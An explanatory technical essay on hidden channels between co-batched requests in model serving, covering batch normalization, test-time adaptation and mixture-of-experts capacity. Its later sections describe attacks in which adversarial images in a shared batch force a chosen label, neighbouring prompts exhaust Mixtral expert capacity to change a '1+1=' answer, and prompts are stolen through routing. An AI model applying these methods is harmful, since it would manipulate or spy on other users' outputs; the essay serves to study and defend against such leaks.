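# Hidden channels between requests: when a model diagram wrongly says one input cannot affect another's output

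## What a model diagram says about influence, and what it leaves out

A neural network is a large collection of arithmetic operations. Engineers usually describe it with a diagram that has a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses the result of another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this diagram is called a data-flow graph by compiler writers and a computation graph in machine-learning frameworks. The arrows show only which data each operation needs. They don't specify the order in which operations run, except that each operation must come after those whose results it uses.

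People also use these diagrams to make no-influence claims: if no chain of arrows leads from an input to an output, they infer that changing the input can never change the output. Such claims matter in practice. For example, a company that uses one copy of a model to answer thousands of customers needs one customer's text not to affect another's answer. But the running system also includes hardware, memory and scheduling software that the model diagram omits, and these can add other paths of influence. A hidden channel is a path of influence that exists in the running system but not in the diagram.

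### Reading influence off the arrows

The verification textbook gives a graph of five nodes. Node 3 takes its value from node 1, node 4 from node 2, and node 5 from nodes 3 and 4. No path of arrows leads from node 2 to node 3, so node 2 cannot affect it. If node 2 changes, node 3 still applies the same function to the same value of node 1 and gets the same result. The same reasoning extends to larger graphs. If a node has no path from the changed input, neither do the nodes that feed it, so its value doesn't change. A path makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an operation along the path could multiply by zero.

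*Information Flow Control for Java Based on Path Conditions in Dependence Graphs* (Hammer, Krinke and Snelting, 2006) relies on a theorem of this sort for ordinary software. The nodes in its graphs are program statements, and an edge means that one statement uses a value another has assigned, or that one statement decides whether another runs. If there is no path from one statement to another, the theorem guarantees that no information flows from the first to the second, apart from physical side channels such as timing. This guarantee requires the graph to include every dependency, though it may also contain unnecessary edges. An unnecessary edge can cause a false alarm, but a missing edge could hide a real flow. Analysis software derives these graphs from the program code, whereas a person draws a model diagram to explain an architecture and need not include every dependency.

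One of two standard no-influence claims about the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is that later text cannot affect what the model computes at earlier positions. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an operation called attention lets each position gather information from other positions. In a model that writes from left to right, a causal mask gives all later positions a weight of exactly zero. This removes every arrow in the diagram from a later token to an earlier position, so the tenth token cannot affect what the model computes at the third. The claim holds only if every other operation in the network also prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, and some methods of routing tokens to sub-networks do not.

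Masks can also separate unrelated items inside one prompt. *Judged in Company* (2026) examines systems that grade several items in a single prompt, where the verdict on one item depends on the others. A model diagram shows this influence, since ordinary attention connects all the items. The paper's remedy is either to put one item in each prompt or to use a mask that limits each item's attention to itself and the shared instructions. With the mask, the numbers that encode an item's position must also not depend on its slot, or the slot could still affect the verdict.

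The other standard claim is that inputs in the same batch, a group that the hardware processes together, cannot affect each other's outputs. *Deep Learning with Dynamic Computation Graphs* (2017) describes a typical layer as taking an array with *b* rows of *n* numbers and returning *b* rows of *m* numbers, for any *b*. The formula is the same for each row, so the usual diagram leaves *b* out. The paper also notes that a batch of several input graphs can be treated as a single disconnected graph, which is in effect *b* copies of the network side by side. The copies share weights, but the weights are constants that no input alters, and no arrows connect one copy to another.

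### From the diagram to a running service

A language model produces text one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding appends the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws a token at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely to be drawn. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. Attention uses intermediate results, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens, and the software stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

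Services process requests in batches because one user's text rarely gives an accelerator enough work. A request is one user's input together with the output the model computes for it, and the other requests in its batch are its co-batched requests. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes continuous batching, in which the batch can change at every decoding step. New requests join while others are partway through their answers, and finished requests leave immediately. A request with a long answer may therefore have many different co-batched requests before it finishes.

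A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is the software that arranges all this. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of Alibaba's engine, divides the execution of a request into scheduling, preparation of inputs and stored state, model computation, and updates to progress and output. A model diagram covers only the model computation, and it omits the kernels that carry it out. Kernels are low-level programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, usually on the rows of many requests at once.

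### Two functions, and a definition from 1982

Write $x_i$ for the input of request $i$, including its settings and any random seed. The model diagram denotes a function of that input alone, $f(x_i)$. The deployed program computes something with more arguments:

$$F(x_i;\ x_{-i},\ b,\ s)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ stands for the other requests, $b$ for the batch size and $s$ for state that earlier work has left in memory. Let $c$ collect everything after the semicolon. Non-interference holds if

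$$F(x_i; c) = F(x_i; c') \quad \text{for every } x_i \text{ and all } c, c'.$$

*Detent* (2026), which describes a method for making serving engines reproducible, uses a similar formula. Its batch state includes the co-running requests, the row a request occupies, and whether a lookup in a shared cache succeeded. It also states the assumption, shared with earlier work, that each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input, which in the present notation means that $f$ exists. Some architectures violate this assumption because they contain layers designed to compute with several examples at once.

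Non-interference does not require $F$ to equal $f$. Computers round their results, so $F$ will normally differ slightly from the exact mathematics, but a program that always rounds the results for a given request in the same way still satisfies the definition.

The two functions differ because programmers and frameworks divide the work. In *On-the-fly Operation Batching in Dynamic Computation Graphs* (2017), the aim is for the user to specify the computation for a single instance and for the framework to work out how to execute many instances efficiently. The path argument is valid for what the user wrote, since $f$ takes no other request as input. Extending the conclusion to $F$ requires a further premise, that every running operation reads only what the arrows show, and a single exception makes that premise false.

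The definition itself comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treated a computer as a machine with states, users, commands and outputs. Let $\text{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after the machine has executed the command sequence $w$, and let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands of a group of users $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

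$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(P_G(w)).$$

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the idea as a requirement that no action by one party can influence what the other party later sees. To test this for a language-model service, one would replay a day's traffic with all but one user's requests removed and compare that user's answers with the originals, bit by bit. For such a service, this deletion test is equivalent to the constancy of $F$, because if every background of other requests gives the same answer as an empty background, then all backgrounds give the same answer. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated when it neither interferes with outsiders nor suffers interference from them, and a system completely isolated when every user is isolated. The picture of independent copies implies complete isolation.

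Nobody can check every possible history of a machine, but Rushby presents a theorem that makes it enough to check single steps. The theorem groups the machine's states into classes that look identical to a given user. Non-interference follows if three conditions hold: states that look alike give that user the same output, the same action takes look-alike states to look-alike states, and an action by anyone who must not interfere with the user leaves the user's view unchanged. Someone auditing a serving engine would therefore check operations one at a time, including those that move memory but do no arithmetic.

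Goguen and Meseguer had already used a diagram to show non-interference. In one of their examples, four processes are joined by channels that carry information only to the right, so the other three cannot interfere with the leftmost process. They also warned that verifying that a design satisfies a policy is not enough, because one must also verify that the code satisfies the design, and they named interrupts and memory maps as features to check. The same warning applies to $F$. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) later adapted the definition to machine-learning models, giving each user a policy that lists the domains they can access.

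### Two requests in one linear layer

Suppose a layer turns each pair of numbers $(p, q)$ into $(2p + q,\ q)$, and a batch contains two requests, one per row. If the first request is $(1, 2)$ and the second is $(3, -1)$, the layer returns $(4, 2)$ for the first and $(5, -1)$ for the second. If the second user sends $(30, -1)$ instead, the second row of the output becomes $(59, -1)$ and the first row is still $(4, 2)$.

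Now suppose the serving software adds a step that divides the whole array by its largest absolute value to keep the numbers in a convenient range. A final step adds the fixed pair $(0, 0.3)$ to produce the logits for two candidate tokens, A and B. The first request sends $(1, 2)$ throughout.

| Second request sends | Largest value in the batch | First request's logits (A, B) | First request's greedy token |
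|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 5 | (0.80, 0.70) | A |
| (30, −1) | 59 | (0.07, 0.33) | B |
| (1, −1) | 4 | (1.00, 0.80) | A |

The second user has changed the first user's answer from A to B. Without the division, the first request's logits would be $(4, 2.3)$ whatever the second user sent. The division looks harmless in a diagram for one request, because the largest value in a batch of one comes from the request's own row. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) proposes to catch such operations by labelling each value with the users it depends on. The largest value would carry both users' labels, which counts as leakage.

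The table also shows why a no-influence claim should state which output it covers. Between the first and third rows, the logits change but the greedy token stays at A, so someone who compared only the text would see no effect. As long as the neighbour's row stays within 4 in absolute value, the largest value comes from the first request and the neighbour doesn't affect even the logits, so a tester who tried only such neighbours would find no influence at all.

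Mistakes of this kind occur in ordinary model code. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a fairly common bug in which a programmer reshapes an array instead of transposing it and so mixes information across the batch. The network typically still trains acceptably because it learns to ignore data from the other examples. Karpathy suggests computing a loss from one example, backpropagating to all the inputs, and looking for non-zero gradients at those that belong to other examples. This check is easy to run and works well for that bug, but a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. In the last row of the table, the gradient with respect to the second request is zero, although a larger change to that request would alter the first request's logits.

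### What can cross between requests

In the worked example, changing the numbers in the second row changes the logits in the first, so the content of the neighbour's request affects the first request's output. This is the most serious case for privacy and security, since a user might steer someone else's answer or learn something about what someone else wrote.

Sometimes a request's output depends only on its neighbour's size or presence, not on its content. Horace He of Thinking Machines wrote in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a request's output does depend on the requests running in parallel, but not because information leaks between them. The way a kernel rounds its sums can vary with the size of the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes differences in a token's output to how the hardware adds up that token's own numbers, not to the values of co-batched tokens. *Behavioral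 Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that moving a prompt from a batch of one to a batch of 50 changed the greedy token on 1.0% of prompts. An engineer can test for dependence on content by swapping the neighbour's text for different text of the same length. If the output changes with everything else held fixed, the neighbour's content is affecting it. Dependence on size alone still violates non-interference, since $F$ must be constant in $b$ as well, but it reveals far less about the neighbour.

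Residue, the $s$ in the formula, is what an earlier request leaves in memory. It can affect a later request even if the two never share a batch and the first ended long before the second began. Engines constantly reuse memory, so they need careful rules about when a block becomes free. If an engine released a block too early, a new request could overwrite numbers that an older one still needed. *RTP-LLM* reports that Alibaba's engine waits to release KV-cache memory until all outstanding output tasks have finished, and separately tracks the references that active requests and retained cache entries hold.

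Requests also slow each other down, even though the output can stay the same. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured a request with a 10,000-token context running alongside others with 128,000-token contexts. One longer request raised the time per output token by 38.3%, to 11.08 milliseconds, and two raised it by 79.7%. All requests in a batch wait for the same decoding step, so those that take longer to process delay the rest. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a less obvious cause. A request of a certain shape adds processor work to the loop that drives the engine, and the operating system keeps suspending that loop. Every request the loop controls then stalls, including those of unrelated customers.

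Such delays can reveal that someone else is using the system, which may matter a great deal to a security analyst. The definition excludes them because $F$ returns only the answer, not its arrival time. In practice, though, timing determines which requests are batched together, so a delay can also change the answer wherever $F$ depends on the batch.

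## Batch normalization: a layer that reads the other examples

Batch normalization makes a network's output depend on the batch by design. It rescales values much as the earlier two-request example did, but uses the batch's mean and standard deviation instead of its largest value. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method to speed up the training of image classifiers, and one leading classifier reached the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps.

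### The formula and its cross-example derivative

Consider one feature, meaning one of the numbers that a layer computes for every example, and let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be its values for the $m$ examples in a batch. The layer computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j - \mu)^2,$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta.$$

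The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ during training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Both sums run over the whole batch, so each output $y_i$ depends on every $x_j$. In convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every location of an image, the sums run over all locations as well.

Suppose a batch has two examples, with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore. The first example's value is always 2.

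| Neighbour's value | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | First example's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 400 | 201 | 199 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The neighbour decides the sign of the first example's output. In larger batches the effect is more gradual, and differentiating the formula gives its size. For two different examples $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\gamma}{m\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\left(1 + \hat{x}_i\hat{x}_j\right).$$

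The 1 in the brackets comes from the mean and the product comes from the variance. In a batch with the values 2, 4 and 3, the derivative of the first output is about −0.41 with respect to the third value, but only about 0.20 with respect to the first. A small change to the third value therefore changes the first output about twice as much as the same change to the first value.

If $\epsilon$ is zero, a batch of two unequal values always normalizes to −1 and +1, so the expression in brackets is zero and so is the derivative. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and a standard deviation of 1, the derivative is about −0.000005, which Karpathy's gradient check could easily miss.

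Training needs these derivatives. Ioffe and Szegedy explain that if gradient steps ignore them, each step increases a bias, the normalization subtracts the increase, and the loss stays the same while the bias keeps growing. In their initial experiments, models diverged when the gradient step left out the normalization.

### Training mode and evaluation mode

Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalization, wanted the trained network's output "to depend only on the input, deterministically". So after training, the layer replaces the batch's mean and variance with averages over many training batches. Because these averages are fixed, the layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition per feature.

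Software libraries usually update the averages during training. After each batch, the stored mean becomes $(1-\alpha)$ times its old value plus $\alpha$ times the new batch's mean, for some small $\alpha$, and the stored variance follows the same rule. In training mode, the layer normalizes with the current batch's statistics and updates these running averages. In evaluation mode, it normalizes with the running averages and does not update them. If the stored mean is 3 and the stored standard deviation is 2, the layer then maps the value 2 to −0.5, regardless of the other values in the batch.

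A typical diagram uses the same box for training and evaluation mode, so readers can't tell from it which mode a service is using. Requests in the same batch can affect each other in training mode but not in evaluation mode. A service left in training mode would also keep updating the running averages with its users' requests, and those averages would affect answers once someone switched the model to evaluation mode.

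Batch statistics are sometimes legitimate at inference. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) warns that they often make an algorithm illegitimate because the model no longer makes an independent prediction for each sample, but it describes an exception in object detection. Some detectors propose hundreds of regions in an image, then classify each one in a second stage. A batch-normalization layer in that second stage can normalize over the regions of a single image, so that all the values it uses come from the same request. An auditor therefore needs to know which examples a layer normalizes together as well as which mode it is in.

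### Normalizing within one example

Layer normalization also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes them over the features of one example instead of over the examples in a batch. For an example with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, it computes

$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{x_k - \mu_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad \mu_x = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{l=1}^{d} x_l, \qquad \sigma_x^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{l=1}^{d}(x_l-\mu_x)^2.$$

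RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, does not subtract the mean and divides each feature by $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_l x_l^2 + \epsilon}$. An example with the two features 2 and 6 becomes (−1, 1) under layer normalization and about (0.45, 1.34) under RMSNorm. Neither formula uses a number from another example, so the derivative of one example's output with respect to another example's input is exactly zero in both training and evaluation.

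Transformers normally use one of these two layers and apply it separately at each token position. These layers need no stored averages, and switching modes does not change which values they use. The cases below therefore come from image models, and their success rates don't apply to ordinary language-model services.

### Networks that learned to use the channel

During training, batch statistics can reveal information about the correct labels. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* repeats an experiment in which every batch of 32 images contains exactly two images from each of 16 classes. Each image therefore shares its label with one other image in the batch, and a network can exploit this to lower its training loss. The resulting classifier predicted well on new batches with the same pattern, but showed severe overfitting on randomly composed batches or when it used stored averages.

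Researchers ran into the same problem in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by asking it to pick the matching item from a set of candidates. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) divided each image into overlapping patches and trained a network to predict the lower patches from the upper ones. They used masks so that the part making the prediction would receive only patches from above. This is a no-influence claim about patches within a single image, and the masks enforce it only if no other operation connects the patches.

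Batch normalization connects the examples in a batch. Hénaff and colleagues found that it harmed the later performance of their large models, and they hypothesized that the networks used the batch statistics to get around limits on the information available to each part. Switching to layer normalization recovered much of the training efficiency and added 2% to accuracy. This result fits their hypothesis but does not establish it, since changing the normalization layer can affect accuracy for other reasons.

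*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) tested this more directly. Its method, MoCo, makes two random variants of each image. One encoder turns the first variant into a query, another turns the second into a key, and the network must match each query to its own key among many others. Training ran on several GPUs, each of which computed its own batch statistics. A query and its matching key normally landed on the same GPU, so the statistics could reveal which group contained the right key.

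Their remedy, shuffled batch normalization, shuffles the images before the key encoder distributes them among the GPUs and restores their order afterwards, so the statistics used to normalize a query and its key come from different groups of images. When He and colleagues removed the shuffling, accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, while accuracy on a separate image-classification check soon fell. Shuffling changes only which images share statistics, not the architecture or the training task, so the comparison is good evidence that those statistics caused the problem. He and colleagues wrote only that leaked information was "possibly" the reason.

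The object detectors described above had a similar weakness. When each GPU trained on the regions of one image at a time, the network came to rely on information from neighbouring regions. Evaluation mode closed this channel by using stored averages, and according to *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, such a detector then scored 30.7 on a standard measure of box accuracy. Shuffling the regions among GPUs during training raised the score to 41.7, as did computing one set of statistics across all GPUs. A detector that did not rely on batch normalization in that stage scored 41.1.

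### Attacks on models that adapt after deployment

Image models often do worse on pictures that differ from their training data, such as those with fog or sensor noise. Re-estimating the stored averages on the new kind of picture recovers some of the lost accuracy. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, re-estimating them on 1,000 noisy images reduced one classifier's error on such images from 64.4% to 52.5%.

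Test-time adaptation applies this idea while the model is in use. The simplest version computes the mean and variance from the current batch of test images, which reopens the channel that evaluation mode closes. Other versions also take a gradient step on the batch. Tent, for example, adjusts some of the model's weights, typically $\gamma$ and $\beta$, to make its predictions more confident. An answer then depends on the other requests $x_{-i}$ through the batch statistics, and on the residue $s$ through weights that earlier batches have changed.

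In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured how much control this gives an attacker. In each trial, they picked one unmodified image from a batch of 200 and a random target label for it. They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a few malicious images in the same batch to push the model's prediction for the chosen image towards that label. The test sets were CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, standard collections of artificially corrupted images. The table gives the success rates against the simplest version of test-time adaptation, which recomputes the statistics but leaves the weights unchanged.

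| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 80.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 46.8% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 40 | 92.8% | 100% | not reported |

This influence passes only through the shared means and variances, because nothing else connects the images. Five other methods, which also update weights, were nearly as vulnerable. Across all six methods, attacks using ten malicious images succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of the ImageNet-C trials. An attacker could also try to cause errors across the whole batch. Under the simplest method, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the remaining ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

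These figures show that the channel can carry a chosen answer from one input to another. They are weaker evidence of the danger to a real service, because the attacker knew the model's weights and could read every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, from the same year, describes attacks that required less knowledge.

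That 2023 work created harmful images using substitute models, then used them on the target model, where they lowered overall accuracy rather than producing a particular answer. Of the four defences it tested, only adversarial training, which includes hostile images in the training data, prevented the damage, and it also affected the model's normal performance.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that strong assumptions about the attacker may have led researchers to overstate the risk. They benchmarked existing attacks under more realistic conditions and concluded that adaptation methods were "more robust than previously believed".

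Newer attacks have weakened that reassurance. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the original model, perhaps from a public release, but cannot see other users' images and does not know which adaptation method the service uses. The attacker arranges for a trigger, such as a printed patch on a real object, to appear in the victim's image. The attacker also submits slightly altered images, which the service must process in the same batch as the victim's. The attacker prepares these images by simulating many batches from their own data and optimizing the alterations through the shared mean and variance.

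On ImageNet-C, 88% to 97% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label across five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger. Without the attacker's images in the batch, the rate was at most 0.11%. An attack by Su and colleagues, which Nguyen and Nguyen adapted to the same goal, succeeded in 21% to 54% of cases. The new attack needs much less access than the 2023 attack, but the attacker must still get the trigger into the victim's image and their own images into the right batch.

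Defences have mostly tried to limit the influence while keeping the benefit of adaptation. Wu and colleagues mixed the batch's statistics with the stored averages and used only stored averages in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C this reduced the attack's success by about 50% for a standard model and barely affected accuracy, but they noted that an attacker with more malicious images might still succeed. *MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. It still computes the variance by averaging squared distances from that median, so one extreme value can inflate it. Using a median for the variance as well gave a strong defence but substantially reduced performance.

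Nguyen and Nguyen still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median method, using images prepared on a model with ordinary batch normalization. A defence that averages the model's weights over successive updates limited their success rate to about 13%, but they raised it to about 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping their images. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests another defence on streams in which anything from none to all of the images in a batch are malicious, and compares it with the median method, among others.

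Medians and averages make the channel harder to exploit, but the output still depends on the batch. Using only stored averages and never updating the weights removes the dependence, but it also removes the adaptation. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem too, though Wu and colleagues observe that they usually perform worse than the batched ones.

Adaptation can also let inputs affect outputs outside their own batch. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies a federated system, in which separate participants adapt their own copies of a model and a server periodically combines the updates. Malicious test inputs at one participant can affect the others through the combined model, and the attack was stronger when the server combined updates more often.

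### The conflict with differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model, which is a weaker guarantee than no influence at all. The standard training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that clipping bounds each example's influence and the noise masks what remains.

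The bound follows from a short argument. Write $\bar g_i$ for the clipped gradient of example $i$, so that $\lVert \bar g_i\rVert \le C$. If somebody replaces example $j$ with another, only one term of the sum changes, and

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \bar g_i - \sum_i \bar g_i' \Big\rVert = \lVert \bar g_j - \bar g_j'\rVert \le 2C.$$

The equality relies on every other example's gradient staying the same. With batch normalization, those gradients generally change, because replacing example $j$ changes the mean and variance that all the others use. Each of the $m$ terms may then change by up to $2C$, so the same argument limits the total change only to $2mC$. For a batch of 64 and $C = 1$, the limit rises from 2 to 128. Noise chosen for the smaller limit no longer guarantees the stated level of privacy. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) attributes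 batch normalization's incompatibility with the standard analysis to this dependence among the clipped gradients. Layer normalization is compatible because it involves only one example's gradient at a time.

Unlike the attacks, this conflict can be established without hostile input or an experiment. If the model contains a batch normalization layer, the proof has a false premise, even if the actual leak is small.

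One alternative is to apply the limit to the batch as a whole. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, average the gradients of a batch and then clip the average. Replacing one example can then change the clipped result by at most $2C$, however much the examples in the batch affect one another's gradients.

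The running averages need protection as well. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) points out that training produces these averages along with the weights, so a private method must add noise to them and divide its privacy budget between the two. In evaluation mode, using the stored averages stops one user's request from affecting another user's output, but the averages still carry information about the training examples.

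## Expert capacity: when one user's tokens crowd out another's

Batch normalization lets one request affect another by mixing their numbers. In some mixture-of-experts models, one request can affect another by using up expert capacity that the other needed. The first request's numbers never enter the second's arithmetic, but they help determine which operations the model applies to the second.

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a network whose layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This lets designers add weights to a model without adding much computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 are MoE models.

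### How a router assigns tokens

In an ordinary transformer, each attention step is followed by a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. An MoE layer replaces that network with $n$ experts and a router, which scores the experts for each token and selects the $k$ with the highest scores. For a token with vector $x$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

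where $S(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is a weight based on that expert's score. The next layer receives $x + y$. Engineers call the direct path for $x$ a residual connection. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has 128 and uses eight.

Everything in this formula depends on $x$ alone, so co-batched requests cannot affect each other through it.

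Routers spread tokens unevenly. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the busiest expert in OLMoE, another open model, received more than seven times the average number of tokens. Operators often place experts on different accelerators, and the layer can't finish until the busiest accelerator does. Memory can also be a constraint. *Switch Transformers* (2021) describes a system in which each expert has a fixed number of rows for tokens. If too few tokens arrive, the software pads the empty rows, which wastes computation but still gives the right result. If too many arrive, the software needs a rule for handling the excess.

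### The capacity formula

Expert capacity is the maximum number of tokens that one expert will process in a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give it as

$$B_e = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts per token, $B$ is the number of requests in the batch (written $b$ earlier), $T$ is the number of tokens in each request, and $n$ is the number of experts. The router makes $kBT$ assignments, an average of $kBT/n$ per expert. The capacity factor $C$ sets how far an expert's load can exceed that average.

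According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a common capacity factor is 2, which makes overflow rarer but still possible. A token can use a given expert only once, so no expert can receive more than $BT$ tokens. Overflow is therefore impossible once $B_e \ge BT$, which requires $C \ge n/k$ (rounding aside). The threshold $n/k$ is 4 for Mixtral and 16 for Qwen3-30B.

Because $B$ appears in the formula, another request in the batch can change a request's output even when the two don't compete for the same expert. For example, with two experts, $k = 1$ and $C = 1$, a request of four tokens that is alone in its batch gets a capacity of 2 per expert. If the router selects expert 1 for three of those tokens, expert 1 can process only two of them. If a second request of four tokens joins the batch and all its tokens go to expert 2, the capacity rises to 4. Expert 1 then processes all three of the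 first request's tokens, which changes that request's output.

### Who gets a place, and what happens to the rest

*GShard* (2020), which describes a system for training very large translation models, sends each token to at most two experts and keeps a running count of the tokens assigned to each expert. The software first goes through the tokens in order, assigning each to its highest-scoring expert if that expert still has room. It then makes a second pass for the second-highest experts, skipping some of these at random when the second expert's weight is small. Earlier tokens therefore have priority within each pass, but a later token's first expert has priority over an earlier token's second expert because the first pass finishes before the second starts.

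If both experts are full, the layer's output $y$ for that token is zero, and the residual connection carries $x$ to the next layer unchanged. Engineers call this token dropping. If only one expert is full, the token still receives the other's output, with its weight unchanged.

A dropped token stays in the text, and later layers still process it. It misses only one layer's expert computation, but the effect can spread because attention lets later positions in the same request read from the altered token. If the layer drops a token while the model reads the prompt, the KV cache stores altered keys and values for the layers above, and the model uses them for the rest of its answer.

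### Four tokens and two experts

Suppose requests A and B have two tokens each, and each token uses one of two experts. With $C = 1$, the capacity is $1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 2 / 2 = 2$ tokens per expert. The experts accept tokens in batch order, and the router always selects expert 1 for B's first token and expert 2 for its second.

| Order in the batch | Experts selected for A's tokens | Experts selected for B's tokens | Dropped token |
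|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | none |
| A, then B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | B's first |
| B, then A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | A's second |

If the vector for B's first token is the number 3, expert 1 doubles its input, and we ignore the router's weights, the layer returns $3 + 6 = 9$ when expert 1 has room and 3 when it doesn't. A can therefore change B's result from 9 to 3 by changing one of its own tokens, but not if B comes first.

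A data-dependency diagram has no arrow for this influence, because B's result never uses a number from A. The program graphs of Hammer and colleagues would include one, because A's tokens determine whether expert 1 runs on B's. Karpathy's gradient check would usually miss the influence, because a tiny change to A's tokens normally changes no assignments.

Under the two-pass rule, a later token can also take a place that an earlier token in the same request needed with its second expert. This can violate the other standard no-influence claim, that later text cannot affect earlier positions.

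### Changing the answer to "1+1="

Hayes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this channel to change someone else's answer. They ran Mixtral-8x7B on a batch of eight 12-token prompts, 96 tokens in total. An even split would give each expert 24 tokens, and they set the capacity to 38, a capacity factor of about 1.6. The victim's prompt asked the model to complete "1+1=", which it normally completes with "2". They then ran a random search over the tokens of the neighbouring prompts, keeping the most effective candidates. With the resulting neighbours in the batch, the model answered "1".

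Attention does not connect the prompts, so apart from small rounding differences, the other prompts in the batch could affect the victim's output only by taking up expert capacity. Hayes and colleagues also varied the capacity and the victim's position in the batch, and reported an effect on a second prompt.

If experts accept tokens strictly in batch order, the first three prompts can send at most 36 tokens to any one expert, which is below the limit of 38. None of their tokens can lose a place, whatever the other prompts contain. The last prompt has 84 tokens ahead of it, more than enough to fill an expert. The table applies the same calculation to other capacities. It shows which prompts are certain to be safe but doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds.

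| Capacity per expert | Capacity factor | Prompts that cannot lose a place |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.0 | first two |
| 38 | about 1.6 | first three |
| 60 | 2.5 | first five |
| 96 | 4.0 | all eight |

Under *GShard*'s two-pass rule, this protection covers only each token's first expert, since every prompt's first choices come before anyone's second choices.

The experiment has serious limits as evidence about real services. Mixtral was not vulnerable as released because it has no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues added one. Their attacker also controlled the rest of the batch, whereas a customer of a busy service shares it with changing requests from strangers. And because Mixtral normally runs without a limit, it may have reacted more strongly to dropped tokens than a model trained with them. Hayes and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and called it a proof of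 concept in a "toy experimental setting".

The test shows that influence through this channel can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It did not reveal what the victim had written, although *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) later recovered prompts through a different routing rule, expert choice.

### Weakening the channel and closing it

Operators can make an attack less reliable in three ways. They can shuffle the requests before the experts accept tokens, so that an attacker cannot count on coming before the victim. They can raise the capacity factor. They can also have the router choose experts at random, favouring those with higher scores, which makes it harder to predict which places the victim will need. But as long as an expert can fill up, a request's output still depends on the other requests in its batch. Random selection also adds variation to everyone's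 answers, even when there is no attack.

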